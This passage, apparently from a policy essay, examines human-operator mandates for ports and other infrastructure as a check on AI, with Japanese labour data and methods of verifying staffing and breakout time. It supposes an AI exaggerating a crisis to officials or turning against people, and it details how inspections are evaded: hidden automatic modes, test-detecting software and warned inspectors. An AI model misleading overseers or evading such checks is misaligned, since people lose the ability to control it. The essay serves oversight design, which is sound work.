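Mistakes would also be more likely and more harmful. Engineers would install systems in a hurry during enemy cyberattacks, and officials would have little time to investigate odd behaviour. If an AI system turned against people, few operators would be left at the controls to stop it. An AI that helped officials assess the crisis might exaggerate the need for a suspension, so they should base the decision on evidence that people can check without that AI.

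### Making a suspension reversible

Automatic expiry helps because nobody has to win a vote to bring the rule back. The trucking suspension ended this way. But expiry is a weak safeguard if the same official can keep renewing the suspension. If port owners think each 90-day suspension has a 90% chance of being renewed, they can expect nine more renewals on average, or more than two years without the rule. That may be long enough to justify buying machines that would not be worth buying for a single 90-day suspension.

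A legislature could control the renewals instead. South Africa's constitution allows a simple majority in its National Assembly to extend a state of emergency once, for up to three months, but requires 60% of members for every later extension. This makes a long suspension harder to sustain, but doesn't set a fixed limit that a long war might outlast. But few legislators will vote to restore a staffing rule while their country is under attack. They may be more willing to narrow a suspension, as Ukraine's parliament did with the 60-hour week.

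The law can also limit the grounds for a suspension. It should exclude strikes, as the American trucking rule does, or a strike against automation could give the government an excuse to automate. It could also require loosening the limits before lifting them entirely, as the NRC did. For example, a port where each operator normally checks six cranes might first let each one cover ten. The operators would have to rush their checks, but they would stay in practice and could still refuse to approve a lift.

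If the cranes must run automatically, reserve crews could keep their skills by driving them manually one day a week. Paying the 25 operators from the earlier port example for that day would cost about $500,000 a year, a fifth of their normal wages. The government would have to protect these operators from conscription. Ukraine already lets employers it classes as critical keep some of their staff out of the army.

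The most important safeguard is probably a ban on dismantling manual controls during a suspension. Owners would have to maintain the cabs and independent stop circuits, and let the reserve crews test them every month. New equipment would need the same controls, which matters in a war because owners will have to replace whatever the enemy destroys. The ban would cost little compared with wages, and an inspector could check compliance by asking an operator to move a container with the manual controls. The ban wouldn't stop owners from adding automation alongside those controls, so a government that wanted to reassure its rivals would also have to remove or disable the new machines when the suspension ended.

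## Labour shortages and ageing workforces

A port can't use manual controls if it can't find people to work them. If cranes may move only with an operator's approval, each unstaffed post stops the cranes it covers. The port in the earlier example needs 25 operators to staff five posts day and night, and each post covers six cranes. With 20 operators it can staff only four posts, so six of its 30 cranes stand idle.

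The owner will then ask the regulator for relief. The regulator can let the ships wait, or it can grant a waiver letting four posts cover all 30 cranes, which cuts the time for checking each lift from 20 seconds to 16. It could also accept remote operators in a region where people are easier to hire. Any government that depends on the port will be tempted to choose an option that keeps cargo moving.

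### How many people a mandate needs

A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or 4.8 working 35. If holidays, illness and training take up eight weeks a year, someone on a 40-hour week works 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the post needs five people. If two of the five operators leave a site with only one post, the other three have to average 56 hours a week with no leave.

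Suppose a country requires 10,000 such posts, perhaps five at each of 2,000 power stations, ports, chip plants and data centres. At five people per post, that takes 50,000 people. Japan had 73.47 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2025, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026). In its national logistics plan, *総合物流施策大綱（2026年度～2030年度）* (2026), Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, expects about 18 million fewer by 2050.

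| Posts staffed around the clock | People needed | Share of Japan's working-age population, 2025 | Share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 million | 6.8% | 9% |

Even a country with a shrinking population can find 50,000 people, but a mandate covering whole industries would be harder to staff. Figures in the logistics plan imply that Japan has about 1.2 million bus, taxi and truck drivers, and a law requiring a driver in every commercial vehicle would need nearly all of them.

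The national share also doesn't reflect how specialised the work is. MLIT's *数字で見る海事 2025* (2025), a handbook of shipping statistics, records 28,713 Japanese seafarers on coastal ships. Filling 10,000 posts would take 50,000 operators, almost twice that number. If a tenth of them left each year, the country would need 5,000 replacements annually. If a third of trainees failed to qualify, 7,500 would have to start training each year, and the schools would have to open well before the rule took effect.

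### Japan's forecasts

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 peaked at 87 million in 1995 and had fallen to 75 million by 2020. The official projection, *日本の将来推計人口（令和5年推計）について* (Iwasawa, Beppu and colleagues, 2023), shows it dropping below 60 million in 2043 and reaching 45 million in 2070. Everyone who will be of working age by 2035 has already been born, so immigration can change the figures before then but birth rates can't. The projection assumes that each year until 2040 about 164,000 more foreigners will arrive than leave, more than twice the long-run figure in the previous projection.

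Forecasts of labour shortages are much less reliable. In 2023 the Recruit Works Institute, a think tank, predicted that Japan could be short of more than 11 million workers by 2040 (The Japan Times, 2023). It expected demand for labour to hold steady while supply fell by 12%. But employers who can't find workers change how they operate, and this has already made a considerable difference in Japanese trucking.

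### The limit on truckers' overtime

In April 2024 Japan capped truckers' overtime at 960 hours a year. One study had estimated that, without countermeasures, the country would lack 14% of the trucking capacity it needed in 2024 and 34% in 2030. Reuters reported fears that a third of all cargo could go undelivered, potentially costing ¥10 trillion by 2030 (Malay Mail, 2023).

The Japan Times (2024) reported that airports struggled to get enough fuel and that fruit and vegetables arrived late. But the ministry concluded in its 2026 plan that Japan had largely overcome the 14% gap and avoided major disorder. Companies shared trucks and loaded them more fully, raising the share of capacity in use from 37.7% in 2019 to 41.3% in 2024. They also had less to carry, since freight fell from 2.84 billion tons to 2.51 billion over the same period.

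The Cabinet Secretariat's *総合物流施策大綱（2026年度～2030年度）の案について*, a summary of the plan, now puts the 2030 gap at between 7% and 25%, depending on demand, if the government does nothing more. The government expects its new measures to close even the largest gap. More than half of the improvement would come from shorter waits at warehouses and fuller trucks. Another quarter would come from rail, ships, aircraft, double-length trucks and autonomous trucks, and the target for autonomous trucks is only 1,000.

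Trucking had a lot of slack, because customers kept drivers waiting at no charge and most trucks ran more than half empty. An operator who must spend 20 seconds checking every lift has much less wasted time to cut, so a mandate for ports or power stations would be harder to absorb.

### Autonomous ships and trucks

In October 2024, 43.6% of Japan's coastal seafarers were 50 or over. Coastal cargo ships had 4.4 job openings per applicant that year, compared with 1.25 for jobs on land. The ratio for coastal cargo ships had risen from 1.9 in 2015.

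The Nippon Foundation, a large charity, has funded autonomous ships since 2020, partly to address labour shortages. Four ships had passed government inspection by March 2026, according to its *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). They have Level 4 automation, which means they can navigate without human intervention in designated waters under set conditions. One is a ferry to the island of Shodoshima, and another is a 135-metre container ship that runs between Kobe and Tokyo. Two centres on land can monitor engines and plan routes for several ships at once.

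The ferry still carries a crew. Its operator plans to use the autonomous functions fully once the crew knows the system better, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. In March, the Nippon Foundation wanted autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040, which could leave crews aboard. The foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the 2040 goal as making half the coastal fleet "crewless". A ship built for autonomous navigation with a crew aboard could make most of the change to crewless operation without new equipment, so its breakout time would be short.

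The president of the All Japan Seamen's Union welcomed the project, saying it would lighten crews' work and help attract the next generation. American dockworkers, by contrast, went on strike over automation. A union has less reason to fight automation when its members' jobs are hard to fill and many members will soon retire. Unions in an ageing country may therefore no longer enforce a human-operation mandate, even if they remain strong.

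Driverless trucks are less advanced. Since March 2025 the government and its partners have tested them at night in a priority lane on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway. The ministry hoped to have Level 4 trucks on expressways as soon as possible from fiscal 2026, with one person monitoring several remotely. Tests were still under way in June 2026, according to Asia News Network's *Crisis in Japan as country relies on foreign workers to secure transportation* (2026). The ministry notes that the United States and China already run such trucks commercially, which puts pressure on Japan to catch up whatever happens to its workforce.

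### Whether the shortages are real

Businesses often present automation as the only answer to a labour shortage. They argue that, with fewer young people every year, a rule requiring human operators will force facilities to close. Others argue that employers call it a shortage when they can't find people at the wage and conditions they want to offer. The rule could then make employers offer more, because they could no longer wait for a machine. The Japan Foreign Trade Council (2026) seems to accept part of each argument. It warned that hauliers and container warehouses often turn down work for lack of staff, and asked the government for both automated terminals and better conditions for port workers.

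In trucking, the evidence favours better pay as a remedy for the shortage. Drivers of large trucks in Japan earned ¥4.92 million for 2,484 hours of work in 2024, while the average worker earned ¥5.27 million for 2,052 hours. Per hour, drivers of large trucks earned about 23% less than the average worker, and drivers of smaller trucks about 30% less. Between 2020 and 2024, pay rose by 8% for drivers of large trucks, which only kept up with consumer prices, and by half as much for drivers of smaller trucks. If employers had been competing hard for scarce drivers, wages should have risen faster.

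Part of the reason is that many hauliers can't pass higher wages on to their customers. The ministry blames powerful customers and long chains of subcontractors, which leave little money for the company that does the driving. Laws passed in June 2025 will forbid haulage rates below an official estimate of proper costs, and the ministry has about 360 inspectors to deal with customers who treat hauliers unfairly. A price floor that covers every haulier lets each one raise wages without losing business to the others. The government also offers subsidies for relay trucking, in which drivers hand over cargo midway and get home the same day, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Cooperation for Long-Distance Cargo Transport* (2026) describes.

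Limiting hours without raising basic pay can make the job less attractive. The Hokkaido Trucking Association surveyed 740 companies in late 2024, and about half said the overtime cap had affected them. Of those, 14.2% said drivers' wages had fallen, according to The Japan Times (2025).

The American Trucking Associations has warned of a driver shortage for years. Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco (2019), in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, found that this market works about as well as those for other blue-collar jobs, and that people move into driving when pay improves. Large long-haul companies have often replaced around 90% of their drivers in a year, which suggests they have more trouble keeping drivers than finding them.

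Pay explains less of the shortage at sea. Japanese coastal seafarers earned about ¥496,000 a month in 2023, including allowances, 43% more than the average worker on land. But they spend long periods away from home, and employers hire few of the people who apply. MLIT recorded 8,952 new openings on coastal cargo ships in 2023, 2,024 new applicants and only 484 hires. Of the licensed applicants for deck jobs on coastal ships, 44% were 60 or older. Some applicants may have had the wrong licence or turned down the conditions, and owners may not have wanted others. The number of coastal seafarers has grown slightly since 2015. One of the colleges that train them, in Karatsu, was to stop admitting students from fiscal 2026, according to a chart from the Japan Federation of Coastal Shipping Associations (2025).

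American air traffic control is short of staff despite good pay and plenty of applicants. Controllers earned a median of about $145,000 in 2024, roughly three times the figure for all American workers. But most recruits have to start before they turn 31, many fail the training, and qualifying at a busy facility can take years. Controllers must normally retire at 56. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a National Academies report, found that from 2013 to 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired only about two-thirds of the controllers it needed according to its staffing models, and that some facilities had too many controllers while others had too few.

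The FAA has mostly responded to controller shortages by allowing or ordering airlines to cut flights. In 2023 it let airlines drop flights in New York without losing their take-off and landing slots, because the centre that guides planes in and out had only 54% of its target number of fully trained controllers. During the government shutdown of late 2025, when controllers were working without pay and absences rose, the agency ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. No machine was ready to replace the controllers, so these cases don't show what the agency would do if it had one.

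A narrow mandate could therefore overcome most shortages with higher pay and early training. Raising the pay of the port's 25 operators by 30% would cost $750,000 a year, or about 19 cents a lift. A broad mandate couldn't rely on this, because in a country with a quarter fewer workers, every industry that raised wages would take workers from another. Japan could find some additional workers. Economist Randall Jones, writing for the OECD, recommends ending companies' right to set a mandatory retirement age, usually 60. The country is also admitting up to 22,100 foreign workers in road transport by the end of fiscal 2028. Neither measure would make up for the loss of 18 million people of working age.

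### Workers displaced by AI

AI could ease the shortage of operators by eliminating other jobs. If it displaced a million office workers and one in 20 of them retrained as operators, that would be more than enough to fill all 10,000 posts. The shortage is the strongest argument for automation today, when machines can do relatively little. By the time AI can run a port or a chip plant alone, it will probably have put many other people out of work, and voters may welcome a law that reserves some jobs for humans.

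Matching these people to the posts would be difficult. A 50-year-old accountant in Tokyo may not want night shifts at a port in Kyushu, and under its current rules the FAA wouldn't train a 50-year-old as an air traffic controller. South Korea has begun a similar effort on a small scale, retraining older workers as ship crew. A former factory worker from Gwangju could in theory join a ship based in Busan, according to Seoulz, a Korean news site. The plan suits a country where more than 70% of people aged 55 to 64 already have jobs and many change careers late in life.

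The larger problem is timing. If ports automate in the 2030s because they can't find operators, experienced operators will retire and the training schools will close, leaving nobody to teach a later wave of displaced workers.

### Which countries would ask for exceptions first

South Korea is ageing even faster than Japan. Its statistics office projected in 2023 that the population aged 15 to 64 would fall by 55% between 2022 and 2072, from 36.7 million to 16.6 million. Japan's projected fall from 2020 to 2070 is 40%. South Korea also depends heavily on exports and opened its first fully automated container terminal, in Busan, in 2024. It would probably ask for exceptions at its ports before Japan did.

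China's working-age population is shrinking too, but its unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was nearly 20% in August 2025. It has also begun raising its retirement ages, which were among the lowest in the world. China could therefore fill a limited number of posts for a long time, so if it asked for exceptions to the rules early, competition would be a more likely reason than a shortage of workers. Taiwan may matter most, because it has one of the world's lowest birth rates and makes most of the advanced chips that AI needs.

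Regulators will probably find the first requests to automate hard to refuse. Japan has about 400 inhabited remote islands, and few regulators would let an island lose its ferry for lack of crew. But the technology spreads beyond island ferries. The Shodoshima ferry passed inspection as an autonomous vessel in December 2025, and a container ship on the Kobe to Tokyo route passed in January 2026.

An exception granted because of ageing also has no natural end, unlike one granted for a war or a storm. A regulator could instead require proof of a shortage for each waiver. American employers who want to sponsor a foreign worker for permanent residence usually have to advertise the job at the going wage and show that no qualified American is available. A port seeking a waiver could face a stricter test, in which it had to offer well above the going wage and show that training places it had paid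 for stayed empty.

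## Checking that people are present and in control

A port that gets no waiver has to keep its operators, and an inspector has to check that it does. The inspector has to test four claims, each harder to test than the one before: that the operators are present, that they are competent, that they have the authority to refuse a lift, and that the cranes can't run without them. The legal definition of a qualifying operator covers all four, but an owner can fake each of them in a different way.

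### Counting people

Rosters, badge records and payrolls are the cheapest evidence that people are present, and an inspector can compare them with each other and with a head count. Five posts staffed day and night take 840 hours a week. If the payroll shows only 12 operators, they would have to average 70 hours each with no leave, so some posts are probably empty. This kind of check finds understaffing and workers who exist only on paper. It misses a worker who also swipes in four absent colleagues' badges, or clerks whose job title the port has changed to operator. Cameras over the consoles help if inspectors control them, since a port could pass off old footage from its own cameras as live.

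Visits catch what the records hide, but only some of the time. If each visit has a chance q of finding a violation and the visits are independent, the chance that n visits find it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each visit has a 20% chance of finding the violation (q = 0.2), five visits will find it 67% of the time and ten will find it 89% of the time. More visits also lower the fine needed to deter a port that saves $10 million a year by breaking the rule. The fine has to be $50 million with one visit a year, but only about $15 million with five.

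A warning before the visit lowers q, because staff can fix the problem before the inspector sees it. If they get a warning before four visits in five and always use it, q falls to 0.04, and ten visits find the violation only 34% of the time. Warnings also violate the formula's assumption that visits are independent, because a lookout who warns staff in time for the first visit will probably do so for the tenth. If half of the ports that break the rule have a lookout who never fails, inspectors can't catch more than the other half, however many visits they make.

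American coal mines have done this for years, although federal law forbids anyone to give advance notice of an inspection. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. A former dispatcher later testified that a guard would call when an inspector arrived and that she then paged the miners underground, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The mine's superintendent admitted conspiring to give such warnings, falsify record books and alter the ventilation before inspectors could get underground, as MSHA's *Advance notification of federal mine inspectors still a serious problem* describes. (MSHA is the federal mine safety agency.)

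Mines continued to get advance warning of inspections after the disaster. In 2012 a truck driver reportedly warned another West Virginia mine by radio. In 2015 employees at a Virginia mine used an underground texting system to announce the arrival of inspectors and even the company's own auditors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Federal mine inspectors had tried taking over the phones at four mines as soon as they arrived, ISHN reported.

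Miners warned of an inspection had between 10 minutes and more than an hour to hide problems, according to the Press Herald. An hour is long enough to call operators back to their posts, but not to train them or fit a crane with manual controls. Inspectors who can't keep their visits secret should check for problems that take longer to fix than the warning allows. To find out whether people are usually at their posts, they need evidence from the rest of the year, such as footage from their own cameras or reports from staff.

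### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Even an inspector who works at the plant can miss a great deal. On 24 March 1987, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, received information that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. It ordered the plant to shut down a week later. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that over at least five months, operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or been inattentive, particularly on the night shift, and that managers knew or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) adds that staff had sometimes left the control room unattended or played video games. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once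 on at least two occasions.

The roster was full and the operators were licensed, so a check of the paperwork would have found nothing. The NRC also had inspectors based at the plant. In June 1985 one of them saw an operator at a reactor's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been pretending to be asleep to fool the inspector. The NRC responded to that incident, but the wider pattern was exposed only by a tip two years later.

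Inspectors on a night shift also get tired. Gutierrez (1987), in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, records a claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector there. The claim had passed through several people before it reached the NRC, so it is weak evidence. A janitor had also complained that inspectors were drinking coffee and socialising with the operators. Inspectors who spend years at one site may come to see its staff as colleagues. By the end of 1987 the NRC had a policy meant to limit inspectors to five years at a site, though several of them objected to it.

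NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections* (2014) forbids reactor staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived, and gives inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees. A port could adopt both rules cheaply. But the operators at Peach Bottom probably worried more about their own managers than about inspectors, and those managers tolerated their sleeping on shift.

The shutdown lasted about two years and cost the company roughly $250 million. That was about 200 times the $1.25 million fine, then the largest in NRC history. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that the NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, its first against individuals. The threat of closure would probably matter far more than the fine for a port, too.

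Twenty years later, security guards at the same plant were sleeping on duty. A former security manager wrote to the NRC about it, and the NRC passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which found no evidence. The NRC took the complaint seriously only after a guard filmed his colleagues asleep. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that the agency was much more lenient this time. Tips can reveal problems that visits miss, but only if the regulator investigates them without relying on the company.

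### Testing competence

An operator who is awake may still not know how to work the crane, so inspectors can check certificates, set examinations or watch drills. Shipping has the most experience with certificates, because port states check foreign crews' papers when they inspect ships. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, detained the ship in 688 and banned ships from the region's ports 19 times. Of about 51,800 deficiencies, 1,893 (less than 4%) came under the international rules on seafarers' training, certificates and watchkeeping.

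That low share doesn't show that crews nearly always comply, because an inspector on a docked ship can read the certificates and rest-hour records but can't see who is on the bridge at three in the morning in mid-ocean. Inspections are also infrequent. Authorities in the Asia-Pacific region made 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships in 2025, or about 1.8 per ship, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. If each inspection had a 20% chance of finding a crewing violation, about two-thirds of the offending ships would go undetected that year. Unlike a power station, a ship can also avoid inspection by staying out of port, and some substandard ships pass through European waters this way.

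Seafarers' certificates are known to be forged, but nobody knows how often. Maritime Review's *Fake seafarer documentation remains a concern* describes a list of more than 100 cases reported to the IMO, the UN shipping agency, between 2024 and January 2026. Almost 60% involved certificates of competency, which qualify officers for their jobs, and others involved certificates for work on oil, chemical and gas tankers. The countries most often named as issuers were Honduras, the Cook Islands and Panama. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025) gave an earlier count of more than 150 cases for 2023 and 2024.

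Few forgeries have been found among the world's nearly two million seafarers. This seems more likely to be because few people look for them than because they are very rare, since most of these cases were found when someone emailed the authority that had supposedly issued the certificate. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) says governments also report cases late and in different ways, and it lists digital certificates as one way to improve checks. A national register that inspectors could search from the quay would stop most forgeries of this kind, but not a corrupt school issuing real certificates to people who can't do the job.

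Exams test people directly, but people cheat on them. In 2014 the US Air Force found that 92 officers at a nuclear missile base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test or known about the cheating. A drill is harder to fake. The inspector picks a crane and an operator on shift, then asks the operator to move a container with the manual controls. If the port could choose the operator, it might keep one skilled crew for inspections and let everyone else get out of practice.

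### Whether operators can refuse

A competent operator may still approve everything because the port punishes anyone who slows the work. Inspectors can look for this in the records. The port in the earlier example makes about 3.9 million lifts a year. If its operators refused none of them, either the software made no mistakes or the operators weren't free to refuse. Inspectors can also look at approval times, because an operator who approves each lift after two seconds can't be doing a check that takes 20.

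A port that knows what inspectors look for can make its records look better by asking operators to refuse a few harmless lifts each week, or by having software delay each approval by 20 seconds. Planted errors are harder to anticipate. If the regulator sends 50 unsafe lifts to the consoles over a month and operators stop 40, it has a measure of how often they catch errors and act on them. The crane would need a safeguard that blocks the planted lifts if an operator approves them. The regulator should choose the errors itself, because otherwise the port could tell its operators what to look for.

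Inspectors should also find out what happened to people who stopped a crane. They can compare those operators' pay and shifts with their colleagues', and interview staff privately, away from the port. They can also interview former employees, who have less to lose by talking. After operators were found asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the NRC concluded that managers had discouraged staff from reporting problems upward and had relied on inadequate staffing and excessive overtime. A few confidential interviews might have revealed these problems long before any operator fell asleep.

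### Taking the people away

To test the fourth claim, an inspector can, without warning, ask the operators at every post to stop approving lifts and step away from their consoles. Each crane may finish the lift it has begun, which takes about two minutes, and should then stand still. The inspector watches the cranes themselves because the software could show false information on the screens. If the law uses hourly renewal instead of approval, the test has to last more than an hour.

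This test finds veto rules disguised as approval rules, remote staff whom the port hasn't declared, and backup software that takes over when a person is slow. It is also fairly cheap at a port, where stopping 30 cranes for 15 minutes delays about 225 lifts. At a power station or a chip plant it could be very expensive, so inspectors might test one generator or production line at a time, or wait until the owner is about to shut down for maintenance. But an owner can predict a test timed to a maintenance shutdown and prepare for it.

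Something like this test happened by accident at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where the reactors kept generating electricity while three of the four control room staff were asleep. A reactor running steadily may need no action from its operators for hours, so it didn't depend on their presence from one minute to the next. If a person had needed to renew the reactors' permission to run every hour, staff couldn't have slept through a shift without causing a shutdown.

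American slaughterhouses have a much stronger chokepoint. Under federal law, plants that sell meat across state lines may not slaughter animals without a government inspector, and they can't sell the meat without the government's mark. In 2013, when budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home without pay for up to 15 days, the Department of Agriculture warned that about 6,290 plants would have to stop work on those days. It estimated the lost production at more than $10 billion, and Congress soon provided the money to keep the inspectors working.

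These inspectors work for the government, so the plant can't fire them for stopping the line. A staffing law could likewise require a state employee at each port or power station to give one of the approvals the machines need. Staffing one such post around the clock at 2,000 sites would take 10,000 people and cost about $1 billion a year at $100,000 each. These employees might still have too little time for each check. Under a system introduced in 2014, one inspector at the end of a poultry line may have to check 140 birds a minute, which leaves less than half a second for each.

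The meat chokepoint also depends more on law than on machinery. The equipment would run without an inspector, but the plant stops because buyers won't take unmarked meat. This is enough to control a company that wants to sell its product, but it wouldn't restrain a hostile AI that only wanted the plant's output for itself.

### A hidden automatic mode

A port can pass all of these tests and still have software that would run the cranes without human operators. The owner could turn it off before the inspector arrives and plan to turn it back on in a year or during a war.

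Volkswagen hid similar software in diesel cars it sold in the United States from 2009. The software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They kept passing official tests, and the fraud began to come to light only after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions during ordinary driving.

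A crane's software could also detect a test, for instance because every operator stopped at once. Inspectors could make this harder by having single operators withhold approval at random during normal work, without telling managers. But these tests would not detect a mode that stays off until somebody enters a code, however many were run. Reading the software might reveal it, if inspectors could be sure the port was running the version they had read. Even then, the owner could install a different version the next day.

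Inspectors therefore have to look at what the hardware allows. Nuclear safeguards offer the longest experience of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. States give it the designs of their nuclear plants, and its inspectors compare them with the actual plants during and after construction. At a port, inspectors could trace every route by which a crane's motor can receive a command to start, and reject the crane if only a software setting enforced the need for human approval.

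Such a review works best before anyone orders the equipment. The IAEA's current rules require states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran refuses to apply this requirement, so the agency can't get early designs for new Iranian facilities. If a port owner filed drawings only after the cranes were running, inspectors who found a bad design would have to accept it or close a working port.

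Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened the container or cabinet it closes, but doesn't lock it. These devices matter because visits are few. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 visits to over 1,300 sites, a little over two per site. With q = 0.2, inspectors relying on visits alone at that rate would find a violation only about 40% of the time. At a port, inspectors could seal the cabinet containing the circuit that cuts a crane's power when its operator is absent, and the socket through which engineers update the software.

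Researchers at Los Alamos tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found that a practised person could defeat most of them with simple tools, often within minutes. Seals also fail to deter an owner who does not care about being caught. In December 2002 North Korea openly removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its reactor at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor within about two months and tested a bomb in 2006. The safeguards alerted other governments immediately, but those governments failed to stop North Korea.

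### Breakout time as the target

An inspector who finds all 25 operators at their consoles learns very little about how soon the port could run without them. It may therefore be more useful to inspect breakout time, the time needed to convert the port to run without people, than present staffing. A longer breakout time gives inspectors more chances to notice a conversion before it is complete. The figures in the table are based on assumed monthly visits, each with a 20% chance of spotting the work.

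| What the owner has to do | Breakout time | Chance of detection before completion |
|---|---|---|
| Change a software setting | An afternoon | Under 1% |
| Install sensors and computers already in storage | 1 month | 20% |
| Order, install and test new control systems | 6 months | 74% |
| Also replace the manual unlocking of containers with machines | 12 months | 93% |

Lengthening the conversion from an afternoon to a year raises the chance of detection far more than doubling the number of inspectors does. The figures for longer conversions are probably too low, since large deliveries and construction are easier to spot than a missing operator. The timing test for states, described earlier, determines whether detection comes early enough.

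Nuclear inspectors already base their detection goals on how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which could be turned into a weapon quickly, within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is a year. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that its breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, would be about a year instead of two or three months. Iran put surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete.

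Iran's stored centrifuges were easier to bring back into use than the reactor core it had filled with concrete. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits, and by early 2023 an American official estimated that it could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in about 12 days. Staffing laws should therefore favor measures that are hard to reverse. Destroying a port's forbidden automated equipment or selling it abroad would add more to the time the port needs to automate again than sealing the equipment in a warehouse.

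Breakout time is much harder to measure than staffing. It depends on spare parts the owner may have hidden, on how quickly engineers can adapt the software, and on whether the port's suppliers would cooperate. AI could shorten the software work from months to days. The worst case is a general-purpose robot that can sit in a crane cab or release a container lock by hand. An owner could bring in a few truckloads of these overnight. Inspectors could not detect the plan by examining the port, so they would have to track the robots.

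Governments wouldn't need a long breakout time for every link in the supply chain, though. Self-sufficient AI would need chips, power and robots, and if all the conversions started together, the whole chain would be ready only when the slowest was finished. A government with few inspectors could therefore concentrate on keeping one essential link slow. Chip plants are the natural choice because they take years to build. But relying on one link leaves no margin if the estimate for that link is wrong.

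Current staffing still matters. An estimate that a port would take a year to automate is no safeguard if the operators have already left and the cranes run on a software mode that nobody found. People at the controls can also notice a conversion and report it, which makes the inspectors' job easier.

### What carries over from AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to check whether countries are following an agreement to limit AI development. Inspectors have to confirm that each declared use of AI chips is what its owner claims, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. The paper proposes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, and are whistleblower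 programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

The layers based on people carry over almost unchanged. They are also the closest to ready, while the technical layers still need a lot of research. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people lie. A port with 25 operators and their union has many potential whistleblowers. Once the port has secretly replaced most of the operators, the few who remain may be well paid to keep quiet, so reporting works best before a conversion is complete.

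In a data centre, inspectors would use the power sensors to check that the declared computing adds up to the total the chips could have done. At a port, a power meter on each crane's motor could count lifts, and inspectors could compare the count with the operators' approvals. If the meters show 900 lifts in an hour and the operators approved 700, the cranes made 200 without permission. Inspectors would learn nothing about the cargo from the meters. The count doesn't prove that a person gave the 700 approvals, so inspectors would still need to see who is at the console.

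*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be doing undeclared work, though the auditor doesn't learn what the work is. A train alerter checks on the engineer in a similar way, by prompting them to press a button. Crane operators could get such prompts too. But a machine can press a button or answer a question, and AI is getting better at passing for a person, so a check that somebody is there has to be physical.

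In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras now. This is even more true of ports and power stations, whose important parts are large and easy to see. They also recommend tracking chips from the factories that make them, instead of hoping to discover secret data centres. The equivalent for infrastructure would be tracking sales of automated cranes, control systems and robots. The Chinese company ZPMC makes most of the world's large ship-to-shore cranes, so a government with access to its order books would learn a lot about which ports were preparing to automate.

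Undeclared sites are a bigger problem for robot factories, which look like any other warehouse from above, than for ports and large power stations, which nobody can hide from satellites.

### Secrecy and managed access

Owners and governments will object to letting inspectors in. A chip maker's methods are worth billions of dollars, and its competitors would want to see them. Governments also worry about sabotage, because drawings that show how a person can stop a power station also show an attacker how to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips, and accepts that this could leak sensitive information.

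The objection is much stronger for some checks than for others. A head count or a withheld-approval test reveals almost nothing, but a design review reveals a lot, and it is also the best way to estimate breakout time. Governments could therefore let domestic inspectors study the drawings and foreign ones watch the tests. This would guard against a company cheating its own government, but it wouldn't reassure a rival that suspected the government itself.

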